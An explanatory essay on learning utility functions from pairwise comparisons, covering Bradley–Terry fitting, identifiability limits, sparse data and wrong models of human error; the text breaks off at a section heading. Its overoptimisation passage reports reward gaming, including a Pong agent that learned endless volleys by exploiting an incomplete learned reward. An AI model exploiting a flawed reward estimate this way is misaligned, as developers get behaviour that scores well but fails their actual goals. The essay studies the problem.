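# Recovering a True Utility Function from Sparse, Noisy Feedback by Gradient-Based Optimisation

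## The question, the terms and a running example

Preference learning is machine learning from judgements such as "this one is better than that one". Developers use it to train language models, and researchers used it earlier to teach simulated robots, because people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to score either one consistently. The usual theory is that these judgements come, with errors, from a hidden *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A computer fits an estimate of this function to the judgements, then trains a system to produce outcomes that score highly on the estimate. The question is whether the estimate can match the true function when the judgements are few and unreliable, and what the trained system does if it doesn't match.

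With enough comparisons, an estimate can get arbitrarily close to the true utility function if people err in the way the fitted model assumes and the comparisons link all the outcomes that matter. Even then, comparisons can't determine the function's additive constant. Neither condition holds by default, because nobody knows the exact form of human error and any practical set of judgements leaves out most possible outcomes. Sparse data do more harm than one might expect, because training a system to maximise the estimate pushes it towards outcomes the estimate overrates. But a system can sometimes do well with an estimate that is far from the true function.

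*True utility* is the function assumed to have generated the judgements. *Estimated utility* is the fitted function, which papers on language models usually call a reward model. A *comparison* is one judgement that one of two outcomes is better. Comparisons are *noisy* in that the same person may answer differently when shown the same pair again, and *sparse* in that they cover a small part of the possible pairs. There are about five billion pairs among 100,000 outcomes, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that machine-learning applications now reach hundreds of thousands of items.

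The work has two stages, fitting the estimate and then optimising against it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual version for language models. Developers start from a trained model, sample several answers to each prompt and have a person rank them. They fit a reward model to the rankings, then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

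### Where the method comes from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone began with the fact that an observer does not always judge the same pair the same way. He supposed that each specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, produces a reaction that fluctuates around a typical strength, and that the observer reports whichever reaction is stronger at the time. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, one can calculate the distance between the two typical strengths from the share of occasions on which one specimen wins. In his simplest case, where all specimens fluctuate equally, a specimen that wins 73.1 per cent of the time sits 0.87 units above its rival, where one unit is the size of the fluctuations. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct", but he valued the method because it offers formal checks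 of internal consistency, as he later wrote in *The Measurement of Value*.

Ernst Zermelo worked out a similar scheme for rating chess players at about the same time, with a slightly different curve for the errors. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). Bradley came to it from tasting panels, where palates tire and it is wise to offer few samples at once. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, revisits an example from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared pork roasts from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. One judge preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, the other in 7 of 10. When the two judges' results are pooled, the diets look nearly level, with 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, and a single utility function fitted to the pooled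 data would describe neither judge.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses behaviour instead of stated judgements. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to recover a reward function from the observed behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally. They found that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy.

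In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended learning from comparisons to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. One network fitted a reward to their picks while another learned to earn that reward, and the contractors then compared new clips of the second network's behaviour. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the real reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. In all, people judged less than 1 per cent of the agents' behaviour. The team also trained a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

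### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Write $u(A)$ for the utility of outcome A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their utilities, which is called the *margin*:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a margin of zero into a probability of one half, and a large margin into a probability close to one. Thurstone's bell curve gives a slightly different formula, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

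The running example has three answers to the same question, A, B and C, with true utilities 2, 1 and 0. A beats B with probability 0.731, as does B against C, and A beats C with probability 0.881. The noise assumed by the model is enough to make someone who compares A with B a hundred times prefer the worse answer about 27 times.

The model can be fitted to sparse data because it needs only one number per item, whereas a free-form table needs one per pair. Bradley analyses a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons, in which the third and fourth versions were never compared with each other. The fitted values still give the third a 62 per cent chance of beating the fourth, based on how each did against the other two. That estimate depends on the model being right. Bradley's goodness-of-fit test gave no reason to doubt the fit, but it could not check the missing pair.

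To fit the model one looks for the estimate $\hat u$ under which the observed judgements are most probable. In practice this means minimising the log-likelihood loss, averaged over $N$ comparisons with winners $w_i$ and losers $l_i$:

$$L(\hat u)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\hat u(w_i)-\hat u(l_i)\big)$$

If the estimate gives A a 0.881 chance of beating C, the loss is 0.127 when A wins and 2.127 when C wins. So the loss stays above zero even with the true utilities, which give an expected loss of 0.510 per comparison when the three pairs are equally common. An estimate that rates all three answers the same gives 0.693.

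*Gradient descent* is the standard way to find the minimum. The computer calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the loss, moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. If all three estimates start at zero and A beats B, the estimated probability of that result was 0.5, so an update with a step size of 0.1 raises A by 0.05 and lowers B by 0.05. The more probable a result was under the current estimates, the less it changes them. At the true utilities, the updates cancel on average. A wins 73.1 per cent of the time and each win widens the gap in proportion to 0.269, while B wins 26.9 per cent of the time and each win narrows it in proportion to 0.731.

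With three answers, the adjustable numbers are the utilities themselves. In a reward model, they are the weights of a neural network that takes the prompt and the answer as input, so every comparison shifts the estimated utilities of many answers at once. The network can therefore rate answers that nobody compared, though it may rate them wrongly.

### Policies and the distance they move

A *policy* is the rule or model that chooses outcomes; for a language model, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The *reference policy* is the policy before anyone optimises it against the estimate. *KL divergence* measures how far optimisation has moved it:

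$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the new policy's probability for answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the old policy's. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

*Best-of-n*, the simplest kind of optimisation, draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest estimated utility. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, for an average true utility of 1. With a correct estimate, best-of-2 returns A five times in nine and raises the average to 1.44, at a KL divergence of 0.16 nats from the reference policy. A policy that always gives A has an average true utility of 2 and a KL divergence of 1.10 nats.

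### Four meanings of convergence

Someone who reports that a training run has converged may mean that the training loss has settled, that the estimated numbers have approached the true ones (once some convention, such as setting C to zero, has fixed the constant), that the estimated order is right, or that the resulting policy does well by the true utility. These come apart even with three answers. Suppose judges compare each pair just once:

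| Result of the three comparisons | Probability | Loss tends to | Estimated numbers | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C | 0.471 | 0 | gaps grow without limit | A |
| Order A, C, B | 0.173 | 0 | gaps grow without limit | A |
| Order B, A, C | 0.173 | 0 | gaps grow without limit | B |
| Any other consistent order | 0.055 | 0 | gaps grow without limit | B or C |
| A cycle (such as A over B, B over C, C over A) | 0.127 | 0.693 | all equal | three-way tie |

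The loss settles in every row, but the numbers are always wrong. An answer that has won all its comparisons has no best finite estimate, since raising its number always lowers the loss. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 theorem that finite estimates exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. With one comparison per pair, the three answers meet that condition only if their results form a cycle, which gives them all the same estimate. A penalty on large numbers keeps the estimates finite but does not make them correct.

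Yet the estimated order is right 47 per cent of the time, and A is the sole top answer 64 per cent of the time. When the estimated order is A, C, B, a policy that always gives the top answer loses nothing. Best-of-2 sometimes has to choose between B and C, so its average true utility drops from 1.44 to 1.22. The accuracy a policy needs therefore depends on how it uses the estimate. Abbeel and Ng (2004) give a more general case in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never recover an expert's reward function, but it still produces a policy that performs close to the expert as measured by that unknown function.

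More comparisons make the estimates more accurate. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the estimated gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.19 around its true value of 1, and with 1,000 it is about 0.06. Once every estimate is within 0.5 of the truth, the order must be right. Fang and colleagues point out that the ranking becomes correct as the largest error shrinks, provided the items are far enough apart. A small average error is not enough, because one item can still be badly misplaced.

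That one item may be enough to make a policy fail. Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, with a true utility of −2, and judges have compared A, B and C thousands of times but D only once, against C. D wins that comparison with probability 0.119. If it does, it has never lost, so its estimate climbs above all the others, and a policy that always picks the highest estimate gives D every time. This happens even though the loss is close to its minimum and the estimates for A, B and C are almost exactly right. With 20 such answers instead of one, the chance that at least one of them wins its only comparison is 92 per cent.

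Zhu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. As comparisons accumulate, the standard estimate converges to the truth when error is measured by its effect on the pairs in the data. But in some cases, the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Zhu and colleagues built these worst cases for the proof, so we can't infer from them how often such shortfalls occur in practice. The common pattern in practice is *overoptimisation*, in which true utility rises and then falls as optimisation continues.

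Christiano and colleagues saw a version of it in the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward only to comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Human error cannot explain this, because a program supplied the judgements using the game's score. The agent's behaviour changed as it learned, and the reward fitted to the early clips captured only part of the true reward.

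## What unlimited comparisons would reveal

In the Pong experiment, the fitted reward went wrong because the comparisons covered too little of the game. Suppose instead that judges compare every pair of outcomes an unlimited number of times, and err exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. A property of the true utility function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Some properties are not identifiable even from these comparisons, so no algorithm can learn them from this data.

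### The constant and the scale

Adding 10 to every utility in the running example gives A, B and C utilities of 12, 11 and 10. The margins don't change, so A still beats B with probability 0.731, and all the other choice probabilities stay the same. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the three answers are all excellent or all dreadful. If judges only compare answers to the same prompt, as they usually do for language models, each prompt has its own unknown constant added to its utilities. These constants don't harm training, because a policy doesn't choose its prompts and the constants add the same amount to every policy's average utility. They would matter to a developer who wanted to know whether the best available answer was good enough to show users.

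The scale is unknown as well. Let $s$ be the size of the judge's noise:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{s}\right)$$

Utilities of (2, 1, 0) with noise scale $s=1$ give the same choice probabilities as (4, 2, 0) with $s=2$. Someone who cares a lot and judges carelessly therefore has the same choice probabilities as someone who cares half as much and judges twice as precisely. The Bradley–Terry model sets $s$ to 1, so it measures utility in units of noise. This is harmless if $s$ is the same everywhere, because doubling every utility doesn't change which policy has the highest average. But if judges are twice as noisy on medical questions as on questions of style, the fitted gaps between medical answers are half as large as they should be relative to the rest. A policy that has to trade medical quality against style then gives medical quality half the weight it should.

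### Why errors are informative

A judge who never erred would choose A over B, B over C and A over C every time, which reveals only their order. Utilities of (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) lead to identical choices here, but they can lead to different choices when gambles are involved. Someone choosing between B for certain and an even gamble between A and C would be indifferent with utilities (2, 1, 0), because the gamble is worth 1 on average. With (3, 1, 0) they would prefer the gamble, which is worth 1.5, and with (1.5, 1, 0) they would take B, because the gamble is worth only 0.75. A language model's policy is also a gamble. Whether a model that gives A half the time and C the other half is better than one that always gives B depends on the gaps between the utilities, which the order doesn't reveal.

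A judge's errors reveal the size of the gap between two utilities if one knows the *link*, the function that turns that gap into a choice probability. Under a logistic link, a judge with utilities (3, 1, 0) for A, B and C picks A over B 88.1 per cent of the time, against 73.1 per cent for a judge with utilities (2, 1, 0). The formula $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ recovers the gap from a frequency $p$, giving 2 for 0.881 and 1 for 0.731. So a judge who errs in a known way reveals more than one who never errs. To reveal the gaps, a perfect judge would have to answer questions about gambles. If they are indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.5 and C otherwise, the utility of B must be halfway between those of A and C.

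All this depends on the link. Under Thurstone's bell curve, the frequencies 0.731 (A over B), 0.731 (B over C) and 0.881 (A over C) correspond to gaps of 0.616, 0.616 and 1.179, in units of the spread of the difference between two reactions. (The earlier figure of 0.87 for a frequency of 0.731 uses the spread of a single reaction.) The first two gaps sum to 1.232, not 1.179, so if the bell curve were right, A would beat C 89.1 per cent of the time, not 88.1. Unlimited comparisons would reveal this discrepancy, although it takes about 9,000 comparisons of each pair for it to reach two standard errors.

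However, any link that gives 0.731 at a gap of 1 and 0.881 at a gap of 2 passes this check, and testing the rest of the curve would require more outcomes. The check can also miss noise that varies between pairs. Suppose the true utilities are (3, 1, 0), and the noise is 2 when judges compare A with B, 1 for B with C and 1.5 for A with C. The frequencies are again 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, so the fitted utilities are (2, 1, 0) and pass the check despite being wrong. If the noise can differ freely between pairs, choice frequencies reveal only the order of the utilities.

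### Comparisons that record only the winner

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the best language model from *ordinal* comparisons, which record which answer is better but not by how much. They assume finitely many prompts and answers, and a single developer with a preference over whole models. This preference ranks any two models, has no cycles, and satisfies the continuity and independence axioms, so it can be written as a sum of utilities over prompts and answers. They also assume that the comparisons contain no errors and that the algorithm must choose from a set of feasible models, which represents those that training could reach.

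The proof needs only two feasible models that differ on two prompts, where each model has the better answer to one of them. Two developers could agree on which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would produce identical data, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other wins on two of the three prompts with improvements worth 0.2 each.

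The limit on feasible models is essential here because, if training could produce any model, the developer would take the best answer to each prompt, and the order of the answers would be enough to find it. Real training does involve trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples had a higher loss than at the start.

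The theorem assumes error-free comparisons, so it doesn't contradict the point about noise. If the two developers erred as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and answered each question many times, their choice frequencies would differ and would show which prompt each cared about more. Whitfill and Slocum grant that repeated comparisons could in theory do this, but object that real datasets typically contain each pair only once, so there are no frequencies to compare. They also doubt that frequencies measure importance. People will almost always pick the answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they will almost always pick the one without dangerous medical advice, so the two improvements look about equally large.

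I see no way to answer that second objection using only comparisons of single answers. How often people prefer one answer to another shows how easily they can tell the two apart. We can infer how much the difference matters only if we make an assumption about their errors.

 

Even if the assumption holds, large margins are hard to measure. At a margin of 10, the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and no feasible number of comparisons would distinguish a margin of 50 from one of 100.

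Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers directly how strongly they prefer one answer to another. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five labellers stated how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, though no money changed hands. The labellers reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than picking a winner. With enough such data, maximising the fitted utility always selects the best feasible model, provided that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person paying, an assumption that replaces one about errors.

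Their most direct evidence comes from 401 cases in which labellers also judged two whole models, which was practical because the models differed on only three prompts. A version of DPO trained on the stated amounts favoured the model labellers preferred 90.3 per cent of the time, against 83.3 per cent for ordinary DPO. In a simulation where a fixed reward model supplied the judgements, this version earned 50 per cent more true reward. But it was given the exact margins, which people can't provide, so the simulation measures the value of perfect information about preference strength.

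With real labels and ordinary chatbot training, the gains were smaller. The two methods matched the labellers' choices about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent), but the new version did better when each choice was weighted by the stated amount (56.7 against 52.8 per cent). It did worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the stated amounts don't follow the logistic distribution that Bradley–Terry implies. This is indirect evidence at best, because Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic spread for repeated judgements of one pair and assumes nothing about how gaps vary across pairs.

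### Rewards for behaviour over time

A robot or a game-playing program earns reward at every step, but judges usually see only stretches of behaviour. A *trajectory* is a whole course of behaviour from a starting state. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at each later step multiplied by a further factor of $\gamma$, a discount factor below 1. The return serves as the utility here, and many different reward functions can produce the same returns.

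*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the changes to a reward function that can't be detected from a given kind of data, and examines whether they affect the policy one wants to compute. The table lists the main ones, assuming logistic noise of known size and an environment that stays the same.

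| Transformation | Effect on the rewards | Can comparisons of whole trajectories detect it? | Does it keep the optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ | Only if $\Phi$ differs between starting states | Yes |
| Redistribution over next states | Moves reward between an action's possible results, keeping its expected reward | Yes, for results that can occur | Yes |
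| Positive scaling | Multiplies every reward by the same positive number | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-preserving monotonic change | Stretches or squeezes rewards, keeping their order and the position of zero | Generally | Not always |
| Optimality-preserving change | Alters rewards in any way that leaves the best actions in each state the same | Generally | Yes |
| Masking of unreachable steps | Gives any reward to steps that can't occur from a starting state | No | Yes, in every state the policy can reach |

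Potential shaping is the least obvious of these. The potential $\Phi$ is a function that assigns a number to each state, with zero for any state where the task ends. For example, a robot might travel from Start to Goal through either Hill or Valley, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 2 at Start, 10 at Hill, and 0 at Valley and Goal.

| Step or route | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
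| Start to Hill | 0 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Hill to Goal | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Start to Valley | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
| Valley to Goal | 4 | 4 + 0 − 0 = 4 |
| Return through Hill | 9 | 7 |
| Return through Valley | 7.6 | 5.6 |

The rewards for single steps look different, but both returns have fallen by exactly 2, the potential at Start. The potential added at the end of one step is subtracted at the beginning of the next, so only the potential subtracted at Start remains. The Hill route is still better by 1.4, so a judge with logistic noise of size 1 picks it 80.2 per cent of the time under either set of rewards.

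Skalse and colleagues prove that if judges compare all possible trajectories from the starting states, with logistic noise of known size, the choice frequencies determine the return of every such trajectory up to a single constant. This is because, as with A, B and C, the frequencies give the difference in return between any two trajectories. The constant shifts every policy's expected return equally, so a policy that is optimal for the fitted reward is also optimal for the true reward. If the size of the noise is unknown, the returns are also undetermined up to a positive factor, which doesn't change the optimal policy either. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, which may not be enough to find the best policy in an environment with chance events.

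The guarantee applies only to the environment in which judges made the comparisons. Suppose the road beyond Hill closes, so a robot that goes there stops and earns nothing more. By the true rewards, Hill is now worth 0 and Valley 7.6. By the shaped rewards, Hill is worth 7 and Valley 5.6, so a robot following them goes to Hill. The comparisons never separated the reward for reaching Hill from the reward for going on to Goal. A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. At 0.5, the true returns are 5 through Hill and 6 through Valley, while the shaped returns are 7 and 4. If someone builds a new road straight from Start to Goal, the old comparisons contain no information about its reward, so the estimate depends on how the fitted model extrapolates.

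Comparing shorter stretches would help in the first two cases. A judge who compared the single step to Hill with the single step to Valley would prefer Valley, which rules out the shaped rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of stretches of every length, including single steps, determine the reward of every step that can occur. Comparing clips of one fixed length would determine less, because adding the same amount to every step's reward raises every clip's total equally. That addition could matter in a task where the policy can finish early.

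A reward function learned from demonstrations transfers less well to a changed environment than one learned from comparisons. An expert chooses actions by their expected reward, so the choice doesn't show how that reward divides among an action's possible results. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of those results change, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give the affected actions any expected reward. Comparisons of whole trajectories avoid this particular problem because judges see which result occurred.

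### When finite data don't approach the infinite case

A utility function or a preference is *recoverable* if estimates from finite data get ever closer to it as the data grow. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) shows that a preference can be identifiable without being recoverable. In its example, a subject chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. The experimenter assumes only that the preference is continuous, meaning that a strict preference between two outcomes survives small enough changes to both. If the experimenter could see the choices between all fractions strictly between 0 and 1, continuity would determine the rest of the preference, including that 1 is at least as good as 0. But after any finite number of those choices, some continuous preference fits them all and ranks 0 strictly above 1.

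*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) gives a similar example with an explicit formula. Suppose the smallest number the subject has seen is 0.001. A utility function could start at 1 for the number 0, fall to 0 at 0.0005, and then rise in a straight line back to 1 at the number 1. This function agrees with every choice because it rises across the whole range the subject has seen, but it rates the worst outcome as highly as the best. Further comparisons closer to 0 only narrow the interval over which the function falls. In the limit, the fitted preference treats 0 as equal to every other number, although the subject thinks it worse than all of them.

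Continuity rules out a sudden jump but doesn't limit how steep a change can be. Finite data therefore always leave room for a steep change between data points, although infinite data would not. Chambers and colleagues prove that, whatever the subject's preference, a sequence of continuous preferences can fit more and more of the data and yet converge to indifference between everything. A neural network whose weights can grow without limit can likewise form ever steeper changes between the outcomes in its data.

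For judges who never err, the 2019 paper gives conditions under which every preference that fits the data converges to the true one. The outcomes compared must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible outcome, and every pair of them must eventually be compared. The candidate preferences must be *locally strict*, which rules out regions of indifference. Wherever one outcome is at least as good as another, there must be outcomes close to those two with a strict preference between them. The set of candidates must also be *closed*, meaning that a sequence of them can't converge to something outside the set. The plunging utilities aren't a closed set, since each is locally strict but their limit isn't. Requiring that larger numbers are always better can fix that example by excluding the plunge. For utilities over amounts consumed at different dates, lower and upper bounds on how much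 utility an extra unit can add can make the set closed.

Little more is necessary when judges make mistakes. Chambers and colleagues suppose that the experimenter draws outcomes independently at random from a distribution that covers the whole space and almost never produces a tie. The judge must choose the better outcome more than half the time in every pair, but the error rate can vary from pair to pair and the experimenter needn't know it. Choosing the candidate preference that contradicts the fewest judgements then recovers the true order as the data grow. So one can learn the order of the outcomes without a correct noise model, but not how much their utilities differ. The result fails if a bias makes the worse outcome win more than half the time in some region. Ordinary gradient descent also can't minimise the number of contradictions, because a small change in the estimate usually leaves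 that number the same.

*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that utilities can converge to a constant even when the estimated preference they represent is exactly right at every stage. In the running example, the utilities (11, 10.5, 10), (10.2, 10.1, 10) and (10.02, 10.01, 10) all imply the same choices as (2, 1, 0), even between gambles, but the sequence approaches (10, 10, 10). Fixing the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 prevents this. For gambles over amounts of money, where more is always better, Chambers and colleagues prove that utilities fixed at both ends converge whenever the preferences do. The Bradley–Terry model avoids convergence to a constant by fixing the size of the noise.

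The 2023 paper also recovers a utility function from noisy choices between bundles of goods without assuming a particular link. It requires the person's chance of choosing correctly to exceed one half by at least some fixed amount, and in one version it limits how steeply utility can change. The utility of a bundle is the number $t$ for which the person is indifferent between that bundle and $t$ units of every good. These numbers only express the person's ranking in units of goods. They don't show whether the step from one unit to two matters as much as the step from two to three, which one would need to know to compare gambles.

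## Choosing a model of how people err and differ

Chambers and colleagues could recover the order of outcomes from an unreliable judge because they assumed that the judge prefers the better outcome in every pair more than half the time. Many human errors break that assumption. Suppose answer B is longer than A, and judges overrate B's utility by 1.5 because of its length. They choose as if the utilities were (2, 2.5, 0) instead of (2, 1, 0), and A wins only 37.8 per cent of its comparisons with B.

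More data makes this problem worse, because averaging cancels independent errors but not a shared bias. If judges make only random errors, a single comparison favours A with probability 0.731, and the majority of 101 comparisons almost always favours A. If judges overrate length, a single comparison favours A with probability 0.378, and the majority of 101 favours A less than 1 per cent of the time. A goodness-of-fit test can't detect the bias, because the utilities (2, 2.5, 0) reproduce every choice frequency exactly.

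### Telling wants from mistakes

Paul Christiano, later the first author of the backflip experiment, asked in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* what would remain to be solved if data and computing power were unlimited. He imagines a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation. The "easy" problem is to work out from this table, even roughly, what the person wants. He argues that nobody knows how to do this, because people do some things to get what they want and others by mistake, and the table doesn't mark which are which. To do better than the people it learns from, a system needs a model of their mistakes. Better prediction isn't enough, because a perfect model of the judges above would predict that they overrate length, and a system that copied them would overrate it too.

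Armstrong and Mindermann turned this worry into a theorem in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions. If nothing is known about the planner, almost any reward function fits. The same holds for comparisons, where each of these explanations gives exactly the same choice frequencies for the three answers:

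| Explanation | Utilities of A, B and C | How the judge chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates length | (2, 1, 0) | Logistic noise, with 1.5 added to B for its length |
| Likes length | (2, 2.5, 0) | Logistic noise |
| Wants the opposite | (−2, −2.5, 0) | Logistic noise, but tends to pick the worse answer |
| Wants nothing | (0, 0, 0) | Habits that happen to produce these frequencies |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that contains both the planner and the reward. Any such program can generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that only generates the behaviour. The absurd explanations are hardly longer than that. "Wants nothing" needs only the behaviour itself and a reward of zero, and reversing both the reward and the planner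 adds little more than two minus signs. The correct explanation also specifies which actions are mistakes, so it is probably longer. As Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an algorithm that learns the planner and the reward together and favours simplicity always has degenerate solutions available.

The theorem holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. In a language where typical human errors take few lines to write, the sensible explanation might be the shortest. But choosing such a language requires the kind of assumption about people that the appeal to simplicity was meant to avoid.

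The best reply is that such assumptions needn't be arbitrary, because there is other evidence about how people err. Skalse and Abate list several attempts to use it. Psychologists have found that people often avoid risk, and that a short delay matters more to them when it is imminent than when it is far off. Researchers have built both findings into methods that infer rewards from behaviour. In 2021, Chan and colleagues tried many models of how people err and confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Another group tried to learn the model of behaviour from data in a separate step, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

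Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny this, but they conclude that we also need what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. An experimenter could pad an answer with empty sentences and measure how much more often it wins. To call the difference a mistake, the experimenter must also assume that padding is worthless. Few people would object to that assumption, but people might well disagree about whether a warm tone makes an answer better or only makes it seem better. The reply therefore works for errors that people would recognise as such, and leaves contested cases open. Even then, Skalse and Abate think that no model of behaviour will be entirely correct, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

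### Where a wrong model ends up

With unlimited data, a wrong model still converges, but to something other than the truth. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify the limit for Bradley–Terry training in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Let $p_{ab}$ be the frequency with which judges really prefer $a$ to $b$, $q_{ab}=\sigma(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))$ the probability that the fitted model gives, and $w_{ab}$ the share of all comparisons that are between $a$ and $b$. The expected loss is then

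$$L(\hat u)=C+\sum_{\{a,b\}}w_{ab}\left[p_{ab}\log\frac{p_{ab}}{q_{ab}}+(1-p_{ab})\log\frac{1-p_{ab}}{1-q_{ab}}\right]$$

The constant $C$ (0.510 in the original running example) is the loss that remains even when one knows every choice frequency. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between the real and the fitted probabilities for one pair. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often judges compare it.

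The answer depends on the weights unless the real probabilities fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which case every bracket can reach zero at once. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give a simple example of probabilities that don't fit in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. To match these frequencies, the utility would have to fall by $\log 2$, or 0.693, from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. That is impossible, because A would have to have a lower utility than itself.

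When all three pairs are equally common, the closest model gives all three answers the same utility. It predicts even odds for every pair, so each predicted probability is wrong by 0.167, and the loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for perfect knowledge of the frequencies. If judges instead compare C with A only a tenth as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the fitted utilities of A, B and C become 1.03, 0.52 and 0. A then comes out best, and the model gives it a 74 per cent chance of beating C, when in fact C wins two times in three. B comes out best if A and B are the rarely compared pair, and C comes out best if B and C are. How often judges compare each pair therefore determines which answer comes out best, even though their preferences are the same throughout and the data are unlimited.

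Pukdee and colleagues also ran a test with 16 synthetic items. They took choice probabilities that fit a Bradley–Terry model and altered them so that no such model fit but the closest one stayed the same. Then they trained a small neural network on samples from both the original and altered probabilities.

| | Average error in choice probabilities, 128 comparisons | Average error in choice probabilities, 131,072 comparisons | Error in fitted utilities, 131,072 comparisons |
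|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry correct | 0.069 | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| Bradley–Terry wrong | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.073 |

A thousandfold increase in data cut the error by 60 per cent when the model was right and by only 35 per cent when it was wrong. The network trained on the altered data did at least as well on the measure in the last column, the distance from the closest Bradley–Terry model. A developer who checked only whether the fitted utilities stabilised would not have noticed that the model was wrong. The utilities were also correct in this test, but only because Pukdee and colleagues altered the probabilities in a way meant to keep them correct. In the three-way cycle example, the closest model depends on who chose the pairs.

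A good fit isn't proof of a meaningful utility either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits whenever the preferred and the rejected answer to a prompt come independently from two separate sources, as when a developer labels a strong model's answers as preferred and a weak model's as rejected. The fitted utility of an answer is then

$$\hat u(y)=\log\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

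where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the strong and the weak model produce it. An answer scores highly if it is typical of the strong model, even if what makes it typical is a favourite phrase. If the preferred answer is instead an edited version of the rejected one, the two aren't independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

One can avoid assuming a particular link function by not estimating utilities at all. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with an Unknown Link Function*, Zhang and Ying (2025) make a small random change to a policy and have judges compare batches of behaviour from before and after the change. The algorithm estimates only which version is better, then moves the policy in that direction. Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes barely affect the true reward, to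 within a limit set by how well judges can tell policies apart. The method still requires judges who lean towards the better policy.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

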